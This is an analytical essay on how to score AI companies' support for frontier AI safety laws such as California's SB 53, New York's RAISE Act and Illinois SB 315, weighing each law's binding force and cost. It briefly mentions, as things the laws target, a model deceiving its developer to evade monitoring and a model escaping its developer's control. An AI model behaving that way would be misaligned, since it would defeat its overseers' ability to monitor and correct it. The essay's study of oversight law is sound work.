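# Scoring AI developers by the cost and binding force of the laws they endorse

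## What is being scored: developers, laws and endorsements

Companies that build advanced AI systems regularly take public positions on laws that would govern them. Outsiders often treat support for such laws as evidence that a company takes safety seriously, and scorecards such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch include advocacy in their grading. But the laws vary greatly in what they demand. Suppose one developer endorses a law requiring it to publish documents that are already on its website, while another endorses a law allowing people harmed by a model to sue the company that built it. A simple count of endorsements would score the two equally, although the second developer has accepted a risk of large court awards and the first has accepted almost nothing new.

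A more informative score would weight each endorsement by what the law requires and what it costs the company. Such a score needs agreed terms, most of which come from state legislation because Congress has not yet passed a general law on the safety of the most advanced models.

### Frontier developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI. Legislators need a more precise test than "most capable", and most use computing power. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online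 archive of AI laws. The law counts anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, as a frontier developer. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

It is hard to determine which companies cross the threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine regulatory frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, used public estimates from the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026. It counted only three models above 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and concluded that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. That is probably an undercount, because the figures are outside estimates and the statute also counts computing power that a developer spends on a model after the first training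 run. Coverage matters for scoring because a company takes on no compliance costs by endorsing a law that does not apply to it.

Frontier models can be defined by performance instead of computing power. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, defines a frontier model in *Our mission* as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. This definition avoids the problem of undisclosed computing figures, but the Forum uses it to decide who may join, and it has no legal force.

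### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which a developer publishes how it tests for severe risks and what it will do when a model crosses a danger threshold. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its a Frontier Safety Framework. SB 53 uses the term "frontier AI framework" for the same kind of document.

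Companies began voluntarily publishing frontier AI safety policies in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the twelve policies that existed at the time of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and identified nine recurring elements.

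Most of the elements form a chain of conditional promises. The developer names a capability that would be dangerous. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The developer then commits to test for that capability at set times, and thoroughly enough not to underestimate the model. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must tighten security around its weights (the numerical parameters someone would have to copy to steal the model) and restrict what users can do with it. If those safeguards aren't ready, the developer must stop the release and, under some frameworks, development too. The remaining elements are internal or external oversight and a procedure for revising the framework.

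METR found all nine elements in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. xAI's had six, lacking conditions for halting development, a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing, and a timetable for evaluations. These counts show only whether each element was present in the versions in force in December 2025. Two frameworks can both contain a condition for halting development while one makes it far easier to meet than the other. A developer that wrote its framework voluntarily can also rewrite it.

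### Four kinds of duty

Laws on frontier AI differ most in who sets the standard and who decides whether a developer has met it.

A transparency law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and model reports and to report serious incidents, but lets them set the safety standard. SB 53 is the standard example. It requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. The statute lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including thresholds, mitigations and cybersecurity, but does not specify how dangerous a model may be before the developer has to act.

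An audit duty requires a developer to let an independent body check its models or its compliance with its safety framework. Illinois enacted the first such state mandate, SB 315, in July 2026. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the change as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. The difference is real but limited, because much of what the act requires is that the company follow a framework it wrote itself.

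Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, or to answer in court for failing to take reasonable care to prevent it. Two bills in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let plaintiffs hold the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). (An AI agent is a system that takes actions on a computer or network by itself.)

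Liability differs from the fines that back up other duties because those fines are capped, while damages generally grow with the harm. SB 53 carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only California's attorney general can seek. Illinois sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the act creates no private right of action, so injured people cannot sue under it. The catastrophes that SB 53 is concerned with start at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A claim for property damage on that scale would be a thousand times the largest single fine under SB 53.

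Licensing is a rule that a developer may not train or release a model until a public authority approves. Under a simple version, a company would send its test results for a new model to a federal agency and wait for a decision before releasing it. The bill that became the Illinois act, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has a provision that resembles licensing but isn't. It bars large frontier developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, but they only have to file a form and pay a fee, and the agency makes no finding that the model is safe.

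A stop order is an order from a court or agency that halts the release or use of a model. The developer does not need permission in advance, as it would under a licence, and may go ahead until the government acts.

A single bill often mixes several kinds of provision. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, combines incident reporting and independent audits with a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring describe it. It is therefore more useful to score each provision before scoring the bill as a whole.

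### The forms an endorsement can take

An endorsement is a developer's public statement, letter or registered position in favour of a particular bill or law. These forms commit the developer to quite different degrees.

The loosest form of support is a public post. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published about 4,000 words on possible federal legislation. His proposals included independent safety tests and government authority to block models deemed unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), and he called the text "an early outline". An outline has no penalty clause and its definitions can still change, so nobody can yet calculate what the proposals would cost. The post falls outside the strict definition of an endorsement because it supports no particular bill, but it gives some evidence of what the company would accept.

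A developer's spoken support for a bill may cover only part of it. At a Washington roundtable with lawmakers in September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, backed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reported that the company supported "parts of" the bill. Based on that statement, a careful scorer would credit OpenAI for endorsing the audits but not the Commerce Secretary's emergency power.

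A letter to a governor is, in principle, one of the easier forms of endorsement to interpret, because it usually comes when the text is final and the governor can only sign or veto it. But a letter can stop short of recommending either. In 2024 Anthropic wrote to California's governor that the benefits of SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, probably outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain of this. Most observers would call that neutral, though some readers took it as support.

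Companies can also register a formal position with the legislature. On SB 1047, Anthropic registered "support if amended", Google "oppose unless amended" and Meta "concerns". "Support if amended" is the hardest of these to score. The company does not support the current text, and the significance of its position depends on which amendments it wants. It may want to clarify a definition, which would leave the law's demands intact, or to delete the enforcement section, which would remove most of them.

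Amendments can change what a company has endorsed, even when its support is unconditional. Legislators added a duty to retain a third-party evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final version, as CSIS recounts, and New York's RAISE Act lost a similar duty before it was signed. Two companies that endorsed SB 53 a few weeks apart could therefore have endorsed versions with very different costs, so each endorsement needs to be recorded with its date and the version of the text it refers to.

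Timing also matters because support that arrives after a lopsided vote is unlikely to change whether the law exists. The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Meta called SB 53 a step in the right direction after the bill had cleared the legislature.

Developers can also draft laws themselves. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. A draft in legal language can be read much more closely than a blog post, but the company chose every term in it, including the ones that favour the company.

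A trade association's position is weaker evidence of a developer's views than the developer's own letter, because an association speaks for many companies and any one of them may have disagreed. For example, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, opposed the RAISE Act. If a company publicly supports a bill that its association opposes, the record should include both positions.

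Silence is the most common position and the hardest to score. A company may say nothing because a bill doesn't affect it, because its trade association is already speaking for it, or because it prefers to make its case in private. Some bodies are silent by rule. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, does not lobby, so its absence from a debate is not evidence of its views. For an individual developer, the sensible default is to record silence as missing information rather than as support or opposition.

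### Two questions to ask of every law

A law's binding force is the extent to which it compels conduct that the developer cannot avoid, rewrite or ignore without a penalty. Its added cost is the cost to the developer of doing more than it already does or has to do under other laws, minus anything the developer gains.

A strict law can add little to a developer's costs. SB 53's duty to publish a framework is strict, and a company that ignores it can be fined. But the act includes the California legislature's finding that the major developers had "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication" of frameworks as an industry best practice. The duty therefore adds little cost for a developer that was already publishing an adequate framework. The act still adds some cost, because it also penalises a developer for departing from its own framework, which makes a voluntary promise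 enforceable.

The same duty can also cost two companies different amounts. For example, a law might require every framework to state the conditions under which the developer would halt development. According to METR's December 2025 comparison, four of the five companies named above had some such conditions in writing, while xAI would have had to draft them and then follow them. A law's cost therefore has to be estimated separately for each developer.

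Baselines also change as laws take effect. Once SB 53 was in force, a second state that copied its publication rules added little beyond paperwork for companies that California already covered. The annual audit is the main new expense in the Illinois law, and a company that endorses the law takes on that expense even if the rest of the act is familiar.

Some legal powers are fully binding but rarely apply. Anthropic's draft bill would let the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge to halt a model, and a developer could hardly ignore the resulting order. But the government could use this power only against a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Baker Botts observe that no incident disclosed so far has reached that scale.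 The expected cost of such a provision depends heavily on how likely it is to be triggered, and reasonable people disagree widely about that.

A law can leave a developer better off. The same draft would preempt, or override, some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If complying with one federal rule is cheaper than complying with several state ones, the saving helps offset the cost of the new duties, and the net cost could be negative for a company that operates nationwide.

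Liability has the opposite mismatch. A developer cannot meet a duty to take reasonable care just by filing something on time, even though the duty may name no document, test or deadline and so look looser on paper than a reporting rule with a 15-day limit. The developer finds out whether its precautions were enough when a court rules on them after the harm has happened, and the damages depend on how bad the harm was.

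## How to measure the binding force and cost of a law

Scoring a law takes two steps. The first is to assess its binding force, which depends almost entirely on the text, so this only has to be done once for all the companies the law covers. The second is to estimate how much the law adds to each company's costs.

### Six questions about binding force

People use the phrase "AI regulation" for very different things. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI rules, puts the United Kingdom's "pro-innovation approach", which has no legally binding requirements, at one end of the range and the EU AI Act, with its financial penalties, at the other. Six questions help to place a law between those ends:

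1. Whom does it cover?
2. Does it require disclosure or conduct?
3. Who writes the standard?
4. Who checks compliance?
5. What is the sanction?
6. Can the developer rewrite its own obligation?

Coverage can be uncertain even when a statute gives an exact number. CSIS counted three models above SB 53's threshold. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* counts none, but still expects the act to apply to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Coverage can also vary within a law. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum writes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026) that the California act requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report, but lets the attorney general sue only the large ones. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million therefore faces no fine for failing to publish.

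A scorer can distinguish disclosure rules from conduct rules by asking whether a company could comply without changing anything it does with its models. By that standard, a duty to describe how it tests for bioweapons risk would be a disclosure rule, while a ban on releasing any model that fails a defined safety test, which the Stanford essay says SB 1047 contained, would be a conduct rule. SB 53 falls in between, because a large developer must publish its framework and follow it. But Gluck notes that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act explicitly requires any specific test.

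Who writes the standard matters as much as its wording. California's SB 53 lets developers set their own danger thresholds, so a company that sets them very high can comply while doing little. New York lets its regulator make rules under the RAISE Act, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. A company that endorses the RAISE Act is therefore accepting some rules that the regulator has not yet written.

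Someone also has to check whether the company complied. California relies on its attorney general, incident reports and whistleblowers, whom SB 53 protects from retaliation and the RAISE Act does not. Illinois adds an annual auditor. According to Cooley's guide to the act, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the auditor must have suitable expertise and be free of specified conflicts of interest, and the developer must send the full report to the state and publish a redacted version within 30 days. An audit's value depends on what the auditor can see, and one based only on the documents on a company's website would add very little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for such audits, includes "deep, secure access to non-public information" in its definition.

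The effect of a fine depends on the size of the company. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest "large" developer, and the Stanford essay says it "may prove trivial" for the companies concerned. The chance of paying it may also be low, since the attorney general has to weigh AI cases against antitrust, consumer protection and other work. New York's attorney general can also ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. An injunction that delayed a major release could cost a developer far more than the $3 million maximum fine for a repeat violation.

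The last question is whether the developer can rewrite its own obligation. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets a large developer materially change its framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company whose next model is about to cross a danger threshold could therefore raise the threshold. The act bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a weak public justification would be legal if it were honest.

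Adding up marks for the six answers would be misleading because one bad answer can cancel the others. For example, a $1 billion fine for departing from a framework would have little force if the company could amend the framework first. It is better to record all six answers and treat the law as no stronger than the easiest lawful way around it.

SB 53's provisions differ widely on these questions. Its incident-reporting duty does well on authorship and rewriting, because the legislature wrote the definition of an incident and the 15-day deadline, and developers can't change either. But the definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The framework duty applies year-round but leaves the contents to the developer.

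### A formula for added cost

Added cost has five parts:

Added cost = (required spending − spending already undertaken) + (weeks of delay × profit lost per week) + (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty) + change in expected liability − gains

Every term has to refer to the same developer and the same period, usually a year. The period matters because duties often start at different times. The Illinois act takes effect in January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), but an estimate for that year alone would miss the audits, which start later.

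Required spending is the money a law makes a company spend on staff, auditors, testing and paperwork. The developer's baseline is what it already spends on things that would satisfy the duty, and this is subtracted from the required spending. SB 53 lets a developer meet its transparency-report rule by putting the information in a system card, the long document that many developers already publish with a new model, so the cost of the card counts toward the baseline. If a company ran safety tests but never wrote them up, the cost of the tests doesn't offset the cost of writing them up. If the baseline exceeds the required spending, the difference counts as zero, because the law doesn't refund the excess.

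Delay is the time by which the law pushes back a release. A company that already tests each model for a month before launch is not delayed by a law that requires a month of testing. The profit lost per week of delay depends on whether customers wait. If they do, the company postpones most of its profit and loses little, but if they sign contracts with a competitor, a two-week delay can cost much more than two weeks' profit.

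The penalty term multiplies the chance of a fine by its size. With SB 53's $1 million cap, a 10% chance each year of one maximum fine costs $100,000 a year on average. For an injunction, the size is the business the company would lose while the order lasted.

Expected liability is the chance of a harm, times the chance that a court holds the company responsible, times the award. The formula uses the *change* in expected liability because injured people can already sue under ordinary law. A new law raises expected liability if it lets more people sue or makes their cases easier to prove. Cooley warns that audit findings may become evidence in litigation, but also expects audits to catch weaknesses before they lead to lawsuits. An audit duty therefore belongs in both the spending term and the liability term, though it could raise or lower expected liability.

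Gains are the benefits a developer gets from the law. The largest is probably federal preemption of state law. State laws can offer similar benefits on a smaller scale. The Illinois act overrides local AI rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own. Protection from lawsuits is also a gain, but including it both here and in the liability term would count it twice. Burdens that fall more heavily on rivals count too, though they are hard to price.

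### Four laws and an invented firm

Firm X is a hypothetical company that sells access to a frontier model and earns a profit of $20 million a week from each new release. All the figures in this example are made up.

Law A requires disclosures that would cost $3 million a year. Firm X already spends $2.5 million on the same work, so the law adds $0.5 million.

Law B requires audits that Firm X does not do now. The audits cost $15 million and delay the firm's yearly release by two weeks, which costs another $40 million, for a total of $55 million.

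Law C lets victims of a catastrophe sue. Firm X's lawyers think this creates a 0.1% chance each year of a $5 billion payout, an expected cost of $5 million a year.

Law D has the same text as law B, plus a clause overriding state rules that cost Firm X $60 million a year. Firm X has a net gain of $5 million under law D.

| Law | Average yearly cost | A very bad year |
|---|---|---|
| A: disclosure | $0.5M | $0.5M, leaving fines aside |
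| B: audits and delay | $55M | $135M, if the delay runs to six weeks |
| C: liability | $5M | $5,000M |
| D: law B plus preemption | $5M gain | $135M, if the delay runs to six weeks and courts restore the state rules |

Law C's average cost to Firm X, $5 million a year, is about a tenth of law B's. But under law C the firm would pay nothing in almost every year and owe $5 billion in a very rare one, which would bankrupt it if it had only $3 billion. The chance of that over ten years is about 1%. The directors could reasonably accept law B and fight law C, and a scorer who reported only the averages would leave readers unable to see why.

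Reporting only the worst case overstates unlikely costs. Law C would rank the same even if the chance of a payout were one in a billion, and audits would look trivial next to any law that allows large lawsuits. The scorer needs both the average and the worst case, and should state the probability behind the average, since that is usually the least certain number in the calculation. If the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1%, law C costs far less on average than law B, but at 1.1% the two cost the same. Nobody can measure that chance precisely enough to tell 0.1% from 1.1%.

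Law D shows why the gains term can change how we should interpret an endorsement. Firm X could endorse it, cite its $55 million burden and still make money. But if the state rules cost the firm $50 million rather than $60 million, law D has a net cost of $5 million, so a total this close to zero should come with a range.

### What existing rubrics count

At least two published rubrics grade AI bills. Williams's *AI Legislation Scorecard* (2024), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group in Washington, lists ten categories of provision that a strong bill should contain, including clear definitions, bans on discriminatory systems, limits on the collection of personal data, independent audits, individual rights and enforcement. The scorecard has no points or weights, apart from a few items marked as a bonus, so two people could agree on every item and still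 disagree about which of two bills is stronger.

EPIC's items overlap with the questions about checking and sanctions. EPIC wants qualified independent auditors, a right for individuals to sue, and power for regulators to make companies delete algorithms built with unauthorised data. It also wants developers that fail an audit to stop using the system until they have fixed the problem. But the scorecard is mainly about automated decisions that affect people's jobs, housing, credit and similar matters, so SB 53, which deals with catastrophes, would miss most of its categories. Williams acknowledges that not every item will suit a narrow bill.

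The scorecard does not account for what a provision costs the developer or what the developer already does. It treats preemption as a defect, on the grounds that a bill shouldn't override more protective state or local rules. The cost formula counts preemption as a gain to the company. Under both methods, a preemption clause reduces the credit a developer gets for endorsing a bill.

The other rubric comes from a project hosted by Stanford Law School, which grades laws against a list of 37 principles for AI. In January 2026 the school's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rated SB 53 on ten of them, using four levels starting at 0 for "absent". Security, transparency and cooperation got a 2, for "partial". Safety, accountability, governance, human-centred design and reliability got a 1, for "vague", and data stewardship and explainability got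 a 0. The main gaps it identifies include the lack of a ban on deployment, an independent audit and a dedicated regulator.

The gap analysis also notes that the vetoed SB 1047 would have scored higher on several principles, because it would have prohibited some deployments, required audits and created a regulatory board. It gives no scores for SB 1047, so readers can't tell how much higher.

The project's earlier scores for SB 53 were much higher. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) gave an August 2025 draft 5 out of 5 for safety, transparency and accountability. The later essay on the enacted law gave it 2 out of 5 for both safety and accountability. The legislature had removed the audit duty in between, which explains some of the fall in accountability. The fall in safety comes mostly from a change in the scoring standard, since the final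 act still required frameworks and incident reports. The essay marked the act down for lacking required tests and a ban on releasing models that fail them.

The August method used a formula, which Stanford Law School's *The Future of Regulation* (2025) explains:

Raw score = 5 × (0.40 × obligations + 0.30 × enforcement + 0.20 × definitions + 0.10 × keywords)

Each input runs from 0 to 1. "Obligations" measures whether the law has enforceable provisions on the principle, and "keywords" counts matching terms. A law with full marks for obligations and enforcement, half marks for definitions and no matching keywords would score 4 out of 5. The size of a sanction barely affects the score. An Illinois act on AI in psychotherapy, with a maximum fine of $10,000 per violation, got 5 out of 5 for accountability, as did the SB 53 draft. Claude Opus 4.1, a model made by Anthropic, produced the scores,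 and the school published them unedited. This is awkward because the project expects one of the laws it graded to cover Anthropic.

None of the Stanford scores has a term for cost or for the developer's baseline. The closest the project comes is the essay's argument that disclosure duties take up executives' time but do not threaten a company's business model as release bans or performance standards would. That judgement about cost is probably correct, but it isn't part of the score. Both rubrics can help a scorer measure binding force, but the scorer has to develop a measure of cost from scratch.

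### Who can supply the numbers

Developers have most of the data. They know what they spend on safety testing, what a week's delay to a release costs and how close their written procedures are to what a law would require. Outsiders can see published frameworks, system cards and release dates, which show part of the baseline but almost nothing about profits.

Developers also have reasons to overstate or understate these figures, depending on the audience. A company that opposes a bill gains by exaggerating its cost. A company that endorses one may also exaggerate the cost, to make its support look like a sacrifice, or may tell legislators that compliance is cheap, to help the bill pass. SB 53's ban on false statements covers catastrophic risk and a developer's compliance with its framework, but not claims about cost. A scorer should give more weight to a figure that runs against the company's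 interest at the time, such as a low cost estimate from an opponent of the bill.

Governments also produce estimates, but these are often poor. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines a proposed federal rule that would have required developers of advanced models to report quarterly to the Commerce Department. The department estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across all affected companies, which it expected to number between zero and 15, or 333 hours each if there were 15. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which have an incentive to give high estimates, said the figure was far too low. There is also little reason to trust the department's figure. Rinehart cites a 2018 review of 200 federal paperwork estimates by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found one that was too low by as much as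 $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

Rinehart then asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer facing the same rule. For the first year, ChatGPT's estimate was 280 hours, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140. He concluded from this and similar tests on two Californian privacy rules that official figures are probably too low. This is weak evidence, since the chatbots had no company data and their estimates differed by a factor of four. Estimates for the EU AI Act are no easier to use. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) gives figures ranging from €400,000 for some kinds of system to 17% of a system's total cost.

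The disputed hours are also the smallest part of the total cost. At the $148 an hour that Rinehart quotes for cybersecurity consultants, Claude's 1,140 hours come to about $169,000. Firm X would lose more than that in two hours of delay under law B. Delay and liability are the larger costs, and a paperwork estimate includes neither.

Some of the missing figures could come from people other than the developers. Auditors' fees would show what an audit costs, and insurers' premiums would put a price on liability risk, which developers can't judge reliably either. From 2028, the unredacted parts of the Illinois audit reports should show how far each company already complies with the act.

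Until then, a scorer can avoid false precision by using bands that each cover a factor of ten: under $1 million a year, $1 million to $10 million, $10 million to $100 million, and so on. The chatbots' disagreement suggests that an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three or four, but an error of that size would move a law by at most one band. Laws A, B and C would still fall in three different bands on average cost, and the scorer would record law C's worst case beside its band.

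## Transparency laws that codify existing safety frameworks

Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 as a narrower successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener's office said the new bill "codifies these voluntary commitments", meaning the safety evaluations and cybersecurity protections that several Californian developers had already adopted. The bill's score therefore depends heavily on the baseline it is measured against.

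Legislators also weakened the bill before passing it. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, reports that they had dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

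### SB 53 duty by duty

SB 53 mainly requires developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. All five companies had published one by December 2025, when METR compared them, and xAI's had the most gaps. The governor had signed the act more than two months earlier, though, so the companies may have written parts of those versions with it in mind. The act requires frameworks to cover ten subjects, including internal governance and the risks from models used only in-house, so even a company with a good framework may have had to add to it. But a developer only has to describe its approach to each subject. A company that rarely hires outside evaluators could probably satisfy the item on third parties by saying so.

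Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Most of the contents are basic, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. Anthropic already published this kind of information in system cards, and told legislators that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had "adopted similar approaches". However, the news outlet Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that most companies shared such documents "albeit inconsistently".

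SB 53 requires developers to publish these reports before or at release, which is stricter than past practice. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card in April. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August. If the models were above the computing threshold, both companies would have been in breach of SB 53 on release day. A company that usually writes its documentation after release must now finish it sooner or delay the launch. A one-week delay would cost Firm X, the invented company in the previous section, $20 million, far more than writing the report would.

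Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, including models that the public may never see. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, and the office keeps them confidential. None of the five companies had a comparable arrangement with the state, because the office had no channel for such reports before the act. The extra work is probably modest, since developers only have to summarise assessments, not run new ones.

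Incident reporting was also new at state level. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They will probably file few reports because the act defines incidents narrowly. An incident can count without actual harm only if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Companies face little embarrassment from filing because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state will publish only anonymised totals.

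California already protected employees who reported violations of the law, but a company that broke its own safety policy might not have violated any law. SB 53 makes it a violation for a large developer to depart from its framework, so any employee can now report a departure under the older statute. The text in AGORA also gives extra protection to staff who handle the risk of critical incidents. They can report a "specific and substantial danger" from catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no rule. If the company then retaliates, it must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

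Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. Companies rarely publish their complaint procedures in full, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of this the five already had. The late amendments removed contractors from the protected group, including the external testers companies hire to attack their models.

Fines can be up to $1 million, depending on the severity of the violation. A developer can be fined for a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a departure from its framework. Before the law, developers faced almost no penalties for these failures.

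Complying with SB 53 therefore costs the five companies different amounts. Anthropic probably had the least new writing to do. xAI had the most to add to its framework, and xAI and Google had more reason than Anthropic to change when they publish their model reports. But none of the duties requires a developer to wait for approval, so the delay term in the cost formula is zero for a company that finishes its paperwork on time.

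### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill than SB 53, then amended it to resemble SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Legislators had sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, and defined large developers by California's revenue test instead of by computing power.

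| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final version |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Revenue test for large developers | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
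| Power to make rules | Legislature decides on scope, with advice from the Department of Technology | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* calls the differences between the two laws modest. For a company that already complies with SB 53, the RAISE Act adds a faster reporting deadline, some filings and a higher fine for repeat violations. It may also add a fee, since Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the new office was expected to charge large developers. The office's future rules are the hardest part of the cost to estimate.

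The value of an endorsement of the RAISE Act depends heavily on when it was made. In mid-2025 a supporter would have been accepting fines ten times as high as those in the final law, at a time when no US state had a law of this kind. By April 2026 SB 53 already applied to every covered company, so supporting the final RAISE Act meant accepting very little extra burden. Anthropic's head of policy, Jack Clark, criticised the New York bill in 2025, when it still had the higher penalties.

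### What a legal duty adds to a voluntary practice

Some developers may not need to change their behaviour at all under SB 53, but their legal position changes in three ways.

The ban on false statements gives the public some assurance that published safety claims are true. Before the act, a company that falsely claimed to have run a safety test mainly risked bad publicity. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest mistake should not lead to a fine.

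The act also sets a minimum standard. A large developer that had never published a framework, or that published model reports only when convenient, must now do what its more open competitors do. Anthropic's support letter to the legislature described this as "creating a level playing field". Anthropic also gains in the cost formula, because the law imposes on rivals an expense that Anthropic was already paying. The standard is low, though, because developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details as long as they describe and justify the redactions and keep the original text for five years.

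Finally, the act requires a developer to review its framework every year and publish any material change with a justification. Without the act, a company under commercial pressure could have taken down its framework or let it go out of date without penalty.

These additions benefit the public more than the compliance spending suggests. They cost an honest and well-organised company almost nothing, but a company that planned to mislead people or withdraw its framework would lose that option. A score based only on average cost would miss this difference, though a company that was never going to do either would still deserve little credit for endorsing them.

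### What frameworks promise, and how companies change them

A penalty for breaking a safety framework does little if the framework itself is weak. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework combining the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%.

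| Area | Median | Best practice across the group |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, since aviation has had decades to develop its safety practices. The grading also involved some subjective judgement and covered only written commitments, so a company could be doing more or less than it promises. The gap between the median and the best practice is harder to excuse, because other AI companies had already adopted the stronger commitments.

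These scores are much lower than readers might expect from METR's counts, because Stelling and colleagues looked for far more specific commitments. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

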